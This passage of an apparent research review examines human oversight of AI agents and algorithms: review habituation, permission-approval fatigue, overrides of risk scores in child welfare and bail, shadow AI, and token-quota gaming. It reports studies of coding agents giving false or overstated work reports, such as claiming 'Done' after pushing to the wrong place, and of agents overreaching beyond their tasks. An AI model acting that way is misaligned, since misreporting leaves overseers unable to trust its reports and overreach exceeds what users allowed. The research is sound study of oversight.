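Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for signs that reviewers become less careful with experience. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents on public software projects in 2025. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that somebody normally reviews before it becomes part of the project. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between people's first reviews and their last.

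Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, mainly because approvals of agent-written changes rose while comments fell. Better code would also produce both trends, since reviewers would have less to object to. The researchers did not directly measure code quality, and all four main agents received updates that year.

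Practitioners describe a similar decline in care. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used AI to help analyse a sample of blog posts, articles and Reddit threads. Many writers complain that agents produce more code than anyone can read properly, so reviewers start to skim. Polished code makes them less suspicious. When no human wrote the code, the reviewer can't ask anyone about the intention behind it and has to work that out before judging the result. These are opinions, some from companies selling review tools, but they suggest why even a conscientious reviewer might review badly.

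In public projects, Agarwal and colleagues also found that human review of agents' pull requests became more common. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, this had dropped to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written ones. This is consistent with the declining number of comments, because more changes can get a review while each review becomes lighter. The reviewer was often the person who had set the agent to work. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, nobody else examined the changes, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones.

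### Can developers rely on the agent's summary?

An agent usually ends a task with a summary of what it did. A developer who was busy elsewhere may well read the summary first, and perhaps check nothing else if it sounds convincing.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 work reports by coding agents with the records of the work, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). It also examined a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then conceded were false or unsupported. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

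Agents often made these claims after doing real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the changes to the wrong place, so the pull request the user cared about hadn't changed. A developer who checked only the tests would have found nothing wrong. The user noticed because the original pull request still showed conflicts.

After a user challenged a claim, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The median time was 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases raise the average. Neither time includes the user's reading and thinking between messages. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

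To check an agent's actions, developers can read a record of what it did instead of relying on its summary. Only 20% of the 203 developers said they logged or audited agents' actions.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

The most common safeguard among the developers surveyed, used by 63%, was requiring approval or a warning before risky actions. This depends on somebody considering the request, but 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review.

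Developers who carefully reviewed an agent's code were not much more careful about approving its actions. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Developers who inspected diffs, however, were less likely to do this for four of the more sensitive types of action, including reading secrets and running destructive commands.

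Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven types of action. The survey can't show why, but it gives managers little reason to expect that a warning about past incidents will be enough to ensure careful review.

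The 61% includes developers who approve everything at a glance as well as those who often approve web searches at a glance but study every deletion. The share who often approved a particular type of action without close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and outside tools. Wu and colleagues treat such approval as a habit and not necessarily a mistake, since a familiar, low-risk action may not need a close look.

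The sample has limits too. Wu and colleagues recruited people through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, and 64% of those who named their country lived in the United States. People who had given up on agents weren't eligible. The researchers also discarded 251 responses that were completed too quickly, which probably removed some honest responses along with careless ones.

All the answers are work-as-disclosed. People had to recall their last month of work and describe how careful they had been, and many would rather not admit to approving things unread, so the true figures for careless approval could be higher. The survey also didn't ask which actions people had approved in advance through their settings, so some may have rated actions they were never asked to approve.

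In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading everything would defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

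These developers saved their closest attention for certain requests. About 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they hadn't expected. One interviewee, whose agent had once asked to delete an entire drive, asks why a deletion is necessary and prefers to do it by hand.

Almost all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access. This makes sense for someone worried about losing files, but an agent can expose a password just by reading it. Many developers evidently see this risk, since 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. They can keep to that only if they know what is in a file when the agent requests access.

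### Approval rates

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they were approving 97%. Anthropic infers that many users click without reading, and notes that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

An approval rate depends mostly on what the agent asks for, so a high rate doesn't show whether developers check the requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, and 10 of them are dangerous. A careful developer who stops nine of the ten and approves everything else has an approval rate of 99.1%. A developer who approves everything without reading it has a rate of 100%. A third, who rejects 30 harmless requests and approves all ten dangerous ones, has the lowest rate, 97%.

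The comparison with plans is inconclusive. People may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, whereas a single command often follows from a plan they have already accepted. The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users may have grown careless, the agent may have made fewer bad requests, or the mix of users may have changed. The approval rate also excludes people who turn off approval requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with them off.

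People who approve something an agent shouldn't have done aren't always being inattentive. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people supervised an agent through a scripted day of inbox, calendar and travel tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the tasks required, and participants explicitly approved most of this overreach. One of the seven actions was reading bank activity to help with a trip budget, and somebody could read that request carefully and decide it was a good idea.

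To find out whether people are paying attention, researchers need requests that a careful person would clearly refuse. Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one request to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the request did not run that command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring.

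According to Anthropic's announcement, 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) stopped the dangerous command, and the rest approved it. Early in a session, people stopped about 17% of dangerous commands, but after 50 or more requests they stopped about 5%.

This is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate. Each session had only one planted command, so the testers had little chance to become suspicious, as they might in a test with many planted errors. But they weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. A developer with a live database would probably be more careful, though the test didn't measure how much more.

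The drop from 17% to 5% fits what developers say about becoming less careful, but it may not be entirely due to fatigue. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the people who saw the command after 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest all along.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Claude Code with an automatic alternative to these requests, and it published the test when it announced that alternative as the default for most of its plans. A similar test by someone else would therefore be useful, ideally with developers working on their own code.

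### Watching instead of approving

Experienced users more often let an agent run without manual approval, but they also interrupt it more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which the user interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, typically about 45 seconds long.

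Anthropic concludes that experienced users aren't necessarily giving up oversight and may be watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and 57% of developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they worked this way. But more interruptions don't necessarily mean closer attention, because someone who has turned off approval requests can no longer reject one and has to interrupt the agent to correct even a small mistake. There may also have been differences from the start between people who reach 750 sessions and those who stopped using the tool after ten.

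Developers seem to interrupt agents mostly to get the work right. Anthropic found that the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In the survey, 65% of developers stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

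Watching an agent work is a better way to catch a misunderstood task than to prevent an unwanted deletion. An agent that has misunderstood a task usually keeps going in the wrong direction for a while, so a developer who notices within a minute loses little time. A deletion can finish before the developer has read the command.

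## When operators overrule an algorithm, are the results better or worse?

A mistaken override is easy to reverse when a developer blocks an agent's command, since the developer can run it a minute later. But a child protection worker who wrongly sets aside a high risk score may leave a child in danger and never find out.

Overrides have improved results in some settings and worsened them in others. Merchants at a car parts retailer lowered profits when they overruled stocking software, and most bail judges in one American study did no better than chance when they overruled a risk score. But hotline workers in Pennsylvania compensated for many wrong scores during a software fault. A common explanation is that overrides help when operators know something relevant that the model doesn't, and hurt when they act from habit or bias. This explanation fits much of the evidence, though few studies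 test it directly.

### The outcome nobody sees

Suppose a county's workers override 100 high risk scores in a year without investigating the families, and ten of the children later go to hospital with injuries. If investigations would have prevented eight of those injuries, the overrides did serious harm. If investigations would have prevented none, the overrides spared 100 families a frightening visit without leading to any of the injuries. The hospital records would be the same in both cases, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the workers had investigated.

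Comparing children whose high scores workers set aside with children whose high scores they followed doesn't reliably show whether the workers were right, because they presumably set aside scores for families that seem safer. The decision can also change the outcome that researchers use to judge it. A child is much less likely to enter foster care if nobody investigates, so if researchers count foster care as proof of danger, a high score that workers set aside will tend to look like a false alarm. Courts have a similar problem, since a defendant who stays in jail can't miss a court date.

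Researchers can randomise who sees a score or whose overrides take effect, or they can use variation that arose by accident. These designs answer different questions. A trial that shows the score to some workers and hides it from others measures the value of having the score, not the value of being allowed to overrule it.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone reports possible neglect, a call screener and a supervisor decide whether to send an investigator. The tool uses county records to estimate how likely the child is to enter foster care or be reported again, and displays a score from 1 to 20. If the foster care score is 18 or more, the county investigates unless a supervisor approves a different decision.

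For about the first year and a half, a fault gave the tool wrong information about some families, often a zero where the family had a record. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the displayed scores with corrected ones in a study of 11,802 reports. The fault created a rare opportunity to study the effect of wrong scores, because nobody could ethically have shown them to workers on purpose.

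Workers often acted as if they had seen the correct score. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. If a child's correct score should have triggered the default, they were about equally likely to investigate whatever score was displayed, even one more than 12 points too low. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families in the 11 to 15 band whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. This supports the workers' judgement, although it covers only families that somebody visited.

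The workers were not as good at noticing scores that were too high. Outside the top band, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with correct ones. When the tool wrongly labeled a report for investigation by default, they still investigated 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all reports with that label.

De-Arteaga and colleagues judged the workers mainly against the model's corrected score, so their study shows that people can compensate for a broken tool, which is easier than improving on a working one. The workers could open the records that the fault had garbled, and they had learned to read them before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether later recruits would do as well. By 2021, at least four of nine call screeners interviewed at the county had never done the job without the tool.

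### Did overrides make decisions fairer?

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical rule under which the county would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more. It reported that the rule would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children, compared with an actual gap of 9 points.

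The county then told the researchers that it used different data for its own analyses, and sent them an updated dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) published the new results in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The table shows the share of children investigated in the updated data.

| Who or what decides | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
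|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Score alone, 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Score alone, default label only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The rule of 15 isn't quite a fair comparison, because under it the county would have investigated about 59% of these children, and the workers investigated only about 47%. But even if the county had used a stricter rule and investigated only the children with the default label, about 27% of the group, the gap would still have been larger than the workers' gap.

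However, the gap in the workers' own decisions was almost the same before and after they started using the tool. On these figures, their overrides mostly kept the tool from widening the gap.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) found a larger improvement. The study used reports from 2010 to 2020 to compare the county before and after it introduced the tool. The gap in investigations fell by 3.3 points, from 11 points, and the gap in removals from home within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to develop the tool, so they have an interest in its success.

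They rightly call the comparison with the score alone "purely theoretical", since the county never meant the tool to decide by itself, but finding out what the overrides contributed requires some such comparison. Their results also complicate the case for overrides, because the gap narrowed mostly among high-risk reports, where the default makes overruling the tool hardest. Workers may therefore have made fairer decisions partly by following the tool.

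A smaller gap between groups is not necessarily better for children, because one group may face more danger than another. The evidence on accuracy is weak. In the original data, the score alone was correct for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. In the updated data, the workers did slightly better, at 50.4% against 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think these analyses can show which was more accurate, because the analyses measured accuracy by later foster care placements and repeat reports, both of which depend on whether anyone investigated.

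### What the workers knew

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors in the same county. The workers often had information about a family that the tool lacked. In two such cases, they overruled the score. In one, the score seemed high because of a father's record, but the call screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In the other, the score was low, but the caller described worrying details about a visiting relative.

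Workers also considered why someone was calling. Parents in a custody dispute sometimes report each other repeatedly, and each report can raise the model's score even if it is made in retaliation. A worker who has spoken to the people involved may recognise the retaliation.

Such knowledge could also reduce the racial gap unintentionally. Several workers thought the tool scored families too high if they had used many public services, and Black families in the county tend to have more records of such use. One supervisor told Cheng and colleagues that the smaller gap was "not the intention, just the outcome". However, five caseworkers said they did consider race, to allow for bias in who gets reported.

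Some overrides may rest on mistaken beliefs. The county told workers little about how the tool worked, partly to stop them from gaming it, so they guessed at scores together and sometimes recalculated one with a family member left out. Many believed that more people on a report meant a higher score. More parents or alleged perpetrators do raise the score, but additional children lower it slightly. A worker who discounts a family's score for having many children is correcting for an error the tool doesn't make, and may underestimate the danger.

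Agreement with the score is also hard to interpret. Workers knew that an analytics team held monthly meetings about how often they overruled the default, and some admitted to following it against their own judgement. "You don't want to be accused of not using the tool," one explained. Supervisors also had to justify each override in writing, which they found tedious. The county's records wouldn't distinguish reluctant agreement from sincere agreement, so even a perfect study of overrides would miss cases in which a worker had useful knowledge but didn't act on it.

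### A randomised trial in Colorado

The best evidence on children's health comes from a trial in a large Colorado county, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. It randomised households so that the teams deciding whether to investigate a report could see a risk score for some families but not for others. The score summarised the family's past records and did not use the current report, and the teams could ignore it.

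Children whose families had a score available went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined measure of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046). The teams didn't investigate more families, or investigate high-scoring children more often. They seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores.

The results for children who scored 20, the highest risk, come closest to a test of overrides. Among those the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team could not see the score, but only about 0.1 above average when it could. Teams that saw the score and chose not to act on it therefore left fewer children in serious danger, though the estimate is imprecise (p = 0.07).

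The score may have helped by directing teams' attention to other information. Teams that could see the score wrote more often about siblings, custody and what was new in the family's situation. The benefits were largest for complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. Grimon and Mills can't rule out that any visible number would have had some of this effect by reminding people to think about the family's history.

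Grimon and Mills also estimated whether the county would have done better still by following the score alone. Colorado law doesn't allow this, so they used data from the families for whom the teams had no score. They compared the teams' decisions with a rule of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores, the same share as the teams investigated. Where the team and the rule agreed, they used the child's actual outcome. Where only the team chose to investigate, they assumed the child would have been no worse off without a visit, which favours the rule. Where only the rule called for an investigation, they tried a range of possible benefits from a visit.

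Under realistic assumptions, teams with the score did slightly better than this best case for the algorithm, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. According to the paper's abstract, people and algorithm together "would outperform" automation, but this calculation can't establish that for children's health. The evidence is somewhat stronger for fairness. Following the rule would have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did on their own, with no sign that the extra investigations would have protected those children better.

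Operators may also stop paying attention to a score. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023 in a large county in the western United States where, because of a technical limitation, only the morning teams could see the score. The morning teams investigated fewer low-risk reports, but the effect was small and faded over time, and there was no effect for higher-risk reports. It is unclear from the results whether the teams had good reasons for returning to their earlier practice.

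### Shops, warehouses and delivery routes

Businesses can measure profit or packing time within weeks, and they can experiment more freely than a child protection agency. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, where software recommended which products to stock and merchants could overrule it. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

The average combines opposite effects, because overrides increased profits for products whose sales were still growing and reduced them for mature and declining ones. A plausible reason is that the software had little sales history for newer products, so the merchants' knowledge of the market was more useful there. For a brake pad that had been on sale for years, the software had plenty of data, and the merchant may have been relying only on a feeling that it still sold well.

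*Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examines Alibaba warehouses where workers get instructions from an algorithm on which box to use and how to pack it. Workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing on average. Sometimes they had a better solution because they knew more about the items, for example that a soft one would squash. In other cases they took a larger box because the instructions were too hard to follow exactly.

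The researchers then built an algorithm that predicted when workers would switch to a larger box and changed the instructions in advance. In a randomised experiment, workers switched for 23.8% of the packages it targeted, compared with 29.5% under the old algorithm, and packed them 4.5% faster. The experiment measured the benefit of better instructions, not what Alibaba would gain by forbidding workers to switch, which might leave them struggling to close boxes that are too small.

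Delivery drivers also leave the planned route, perhaps because they know where to park or when a loading dock is busy. In 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released thousands of past routes and challenged researchers to predict the order in which experienced drivers would make their stops. The winning entry learned the order in which drivers visited neighbourhoods, then searched for short routes that followed it. Entries were scored on how closely they matched what good drivers had done, on the assumption that those drivers' choices were worth copying. The contest therefore couldn't show whether a driver who left the planned route on a given day arrived any earlier.

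### Judges and risk scores

US courts have used risk scores for years to help judges decide on bail and sentences. Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) examines bail in Kentucky, where a tool recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. De-Arteaga and colleagues report in their review that judges overruled these recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties were also more likely to follow the tool, so white defendants benefited more from it. According to Cheng and colleagues, the resulting decisions were more unequal than either the judges' earlier decisions or the tool's recommendations, the opposite of what happened in Allegheny County.

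*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines the use of risk scores in sentencing in Virginia. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but neither imprisonment nor reoffending detectably fell. One reason was that judges were lenient towards young defendants, whose age gave them high scores. This leniency looks like a mistake if the only aim is to prevent crime, but many judges consider young people less to blame for their actions, so the judges may have understood the risk and decided that it mattered less.

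The most direct test of judges' overrides is *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023). They used the nearly random assignment of bail cases to judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Strict and lenient judges receive similar defendants, so the people lenient judges release provide evidence about those strict judges keep in jail. When judges overruled the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

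*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received a risk tool's recommendations about cash bail. The recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, but following the tool alone would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to a person. The trial followed only one judge, who may have been better than most.

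### Is private information the explanation?

Economists call information that the operator has and the model lacks "private information". The nurse who refused to give fluids to a woman with a dialysis catheter had such information, and so did the call screener who knew that a father was in jail. The retail experiment fits the explanation too, because merchants did best with the products the software had the least information about. Some of the most relevant evidence comes from the study of judges by Angelova and colleagues. The successful judges seemed to make more use of relevant private information, while the others overreacted to striking events. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because they had to infer the judges' thinking from their decisions.

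Private information alone is not enough for good overrides. Every bail judge can learn things about a defendant that the algorithm doesn't consider, yet most of their overrides were poor. The Colorado teams heard the details of each report whether or not they could see a score, but children did better when the teams also saw the score. An operator has to judge which facts matter and how much. Vivid details can easily get too much weight, and a worker who doesn't know what the score already includes may count the same fact twice.

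The contrast between information and bias also leaves out overrides by operators whose goal differs from the outcome the algorithm predicts. Virginia's judges cared about blame as well as risk. Allegheny County's workers told Kawakami and colleagues that their job was to keep children safe now, while the score predicted events over the next two years. Judging these operators by the algorithm's target will make some of their decisions look like errors even if they achieved what they intended.

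The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that people should always, or never, make the final decision. It is much weaker as a guide to a particular workplace. The studies cover few kinds of work, most of the tools are simple scores rather than modern generative AI, and researchers usually worked out the reasons for overrides afterwards. A manager who knows only that staff overrule a tool 20% of the time can't tell whether their overrides are more like those of Kentucky's judges or those of Allegheny County's hotline workers.

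## What happens when staff use unapproved tools or must meet usage targets?

Unapproved use, often called shadow AI, means staff use AI tools at work that their employer or a regulator hasn't authorised. If a doctor asks ChatGPT about a patient on a private phone, the hospital has no record of it, whereas an override usually leaves a record because the operator did something other than what the tool recommended. Targets for AI use can have the opposite effect. Some staff run AI on tasks nobody needs, so the records include a lot of use that did no good.

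### Doctors and ChatGPT

*Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, July 2026) analysed written answers from 357 Swedish physicians who used AI in their work. A polling company had collected the answers between December 2023 and January 2024. The four open questions asked how AI had changed the physicians' work, which tasks it could make easier, what had influenced their decision to use it, and what the main challenges were. None asked about unauthorised tools, and the researchers were surprised that physicians described using tools no hospital had bought or checked, mainly ChatGPT on personal accounts and private devices.

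Some physicians discussed difficult cases with ChatGPT as they would with a colleague. One entered a patient's history, examination findings and test results, without identifying details, and got back a list of possible diagnoses. Another had it turn complex radiology reports into letters that patients could understand. Others used it to keep up with research or out of curiosity. Several had programmed their own tools, and one consulted these before making decisions.

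Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software intended for diagnosis, prediction, monitoring or treatment must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the legal requirements, before clinical use. None of the tools the physicians described had passed one, so Petersson and colleagues consider their clinical use unauthorised even if the hospital approves it. Patient letters and literature searches are less clear-cut and depend mostly on the hospital's own rules. On this reading, a hospital could allow the letters by changing its policy, but it couldn't authorise ChatGPT for diagnosis that way.

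The hospital loses its privacy safeguards, because each physician decides alone what to remove before pasting a patient's details into ChatGPT. A rare disease combined with an age and a place may identify the patient even without a name. The hospital also loses information about incidents. Suppose ChatGPT leaves the right diagnosis off its list, and the doctor doesn't think of it either. An incident report would describe a missed diagnosis but probably not mention the chatbot. If this happened to five doctors in five departments, the hospital would see five unrelated mistakes.

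The study can't show how common this is, because it included only physicians who already used AI, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to answer. The physicians also rarely described how they checked ChatGPT's answers. Using a private phone doesn't prove that they were hiding anything, since nobody asked whether their managers knew. Concealed use is also hard to count because a survey can record only work-as-disclosed, and some people may not tell a pollster what they keep from their employer.

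### The script behind the chatbot

Staff sometimes also hide the work that makes an approved tool usable. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case at a university, based on Lee's own field notes and emails. Lee was building a chat interface with Microsoft's Copilot so that non-technical staff could ask questions about a staff development fund. Tests showed that the fund's transaction log, on course to exceed 35,000 rows a year for a single faculty, was too long for the model to process at once.

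Lee wrote a script that combined and summarised the raw data into short report files that Copilot could read. The script was technically unremarkable, and ordinary code is probably more reliable than a language model for adding up a table. Office politics were harder to deal with. On an earlier project, a manager known informally as an expert on IT tools had suggested connecting Lee's work to a centrally managed system. Lee declined, seeing this as a way to bury the work in bureaucracy. The manager later questioned Lee's job title in public. A senior leader then insisted that the new project cost nothing and go through central approval.

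Lee instead continued with academics from other faculties and a research centre. The script, developed in private, became what Lee and colleagues call a shadow system, one that sits outside official governance. They suggest that the politics contributed to this, and that the same script might have become a shared, visible improvement in a friendlier setting.

This is one person's view of a conflict, and the manager might describe it differently. For example, a private script may break when its author leaves, whereas central IT staff could have maintained it. But the case shows how an official success can mislead. Anyone who judged the project by its chat window would think Copilot could handle the whole log, and another faculty that copied the idea without the script would get stuck at the same point.

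### Amazon's leaderboards

AI companies measure use in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. According to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week, and in early 2026 began tracking token use on internal leaderboards. In May, the Financial Times reported that some employees were running AI on trivial tasks to raise their totals. Roytburg (2026) writes in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that Amazon had told staff these figures wouldn't count in performance reviews, but several employees worried that managers were watching anyway. Employees also admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated, one of them after management complained that they weren't using AI enough.

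Amazon closed one of the leaderboards, KiroRank, on 29 May. Amazon said in its official announcement that KiroRank had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI. But according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI" and said that the dashboard, though well meant, had created extra costs. Amazon told Fortune that KiroRank was a test version that only some employees used (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘We may be flying blind’*). The company also said it tracks tokens to understand cost and efficiency, and discourages using them to measure developers' productivity.

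These reports rely on a small number of mostly anonymous employees, so they show that the practice existed but not how common it was. Companies besides Amazon have also counted tokens. An employee at Meta built a leaderboard for its roughly 85,000 workers, which showed more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per worker. Salesforce has set minimum monthly spending targets.

### A quota of 200 queries

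A Chinese medical-device company provides much better evidence of how people respond to a target, because it stored the full text of every query to its internal AI assistant. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies this assistant, which could search technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. The company opened the assistant to about 5,000 office, sales and research staff in March 2025, but only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The chief executive's office then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target once got a warning, and those who missed it repeatedly paid a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay.

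By the end of June, 59.1% had used the assistant at least once. Among those who used it in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Activity rose sharply in the last days of each month. Gong and colleagues classified 31% of the queries as exact repeats or unrelated to work. If that share applied to someone who just met the 200-query quota, the company's count would include 62 queries that probably did nothing for the job. The true number may be higher, since a trivial question about work, slightly reworded each time, would pass as useful.

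In July, headquarters halved the usage target after employees complained about the time it took to meet. Some branches switched at once and others later or not at all, which let the researchers compare staff under the two targets in the same month. The lower target reduced use by about 29 queries per employee per month. Of these, 26 were repeats or off-task, so the number of useful queries barely changed.

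Monthly sales rose by 7% among the roughly 500 salespeople whose results the researchers could see. The salespeople may have wasted less time, asked better questions or avoided a rush at the end of the month, but the data can't show which of these explains the rise. They also came from only eight branches, so the sales figure is less certain than the drop in pointless queries.

### What honest token counts measure

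Token counts are a poor measure of the value of work even if nobody inflates them. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues followed 404 engineers at JetBrains, which makes software development tools, for five weeks last summer. When an engineer's token use doubled from one week to another, the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) rose by only about 10%. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, engineers used 39 to 240 times as many tokens in the heavy-use weeks as in the light ones.

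This is partly because an agent sends the earlier conversation back to the model at every turn, so a long session can use far more tokens than a short one that achieves the same thing. The extra tokens may still be useful, though. In a company survey, 89% of technical employees' evaluations of an agent mentioned using it that week for something other than writing code, such as research or planning, which may never lead to a commit.

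Some executives are more impressed by high use. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive". Because that engineer was already the best, the example may not show how much tokens would help others.

Amazon's position is mixed. An October memo to its software engineers, described in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026), calls token counts a "deeply flawed" way to judge productivity, but also says that usage figures "correlate well with the outputs that matter". It encourages managers to find out why their lightest users use AI so little and whether their heaviest users are producing more. That is a sensible use of a poor measure, though employees who expect to be asked about low usage still have a reason to avoid being among the lightest users.

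### How management loses track

The hospital, the university and the companies with targets had much the same problem. An organisation sets a rule or target, such as no uncertified software or 200 queries a month, that doesn't fit some part of the job. A doctor has to explain a scan to a worried patient today, or a salesperson has 80 useful questions this month and needs another 120 to reach the target. The employee finds a private workaround, and it works well enough to use again.

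Staff then have a reason to keep quiet. The doctor may fear a reprimand, and the salesperson a fine. Lee wanted to keep a manager from interfering. Management therefore sees only that staff obey the rule or meet the target, and decisions based on that may make the original mismatch worse. A hospital that sees no chatbot use may conclude that its doctors don't need one and buy nothing, so the doctors go on using their phones. A company that sees everyone reach 200 queries may raise the target to 300.

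Management can lose track of how work is done even if nobody conceals anything. The medical-device company had every repeated query on file, but headquarters cut the target without looking at those records. It announced the cut in a memo, not a formal notice, and some branches waited for further confirmation. Five months later, in December, 15 branches were still enforcing the old target.

### A sign of unmet need

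Petersson and colleagues argue that hospitals should treat unapproved use as a sign of what their official systems lack, not only as a breach of the rules. The physicians' wishes support this, since they wanted an overview of each patient's medication, reminders about tests and certificates, and help choosing a treatment when many factors mattered. A ban on ChatGPT wouldn't remove these needs. A doctor who broke the ban would benefit immediately, while many of the risks would fall on the hospital and appear later.

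However, unapproved use is an incomplete guide to what staff need. Some of the physicians were just curious. A doctor who asks ChatGPT about a rare disease evidently wants a second opinion, but a specialist on the phone might give a better one. Unapproved use also doesn't reveal the needs of doctors who need help just as much but follow the rules.

Low use of an official tool can be informative, and a quota hides that information. When only 14.8% of the medical-device company's staff had tried the assistant, it might have been useless to most of them, or they might not have got round to learning it. The quota brought in many new users, and the number of queries most relevant to people's jobs rose after the company lowered the quota, so the assistant was clearly useful to some. But about 40% of employees still hadn't tried it after three months of compulsory use. In its October memo, Amazon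 at least gives such employees a way to be heard. It calls a lack of benefit from AI "a finding, not a failing" and tells engineers in that position to document why and take it to their manager.

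## How can one observe what operators really do around AI tools?

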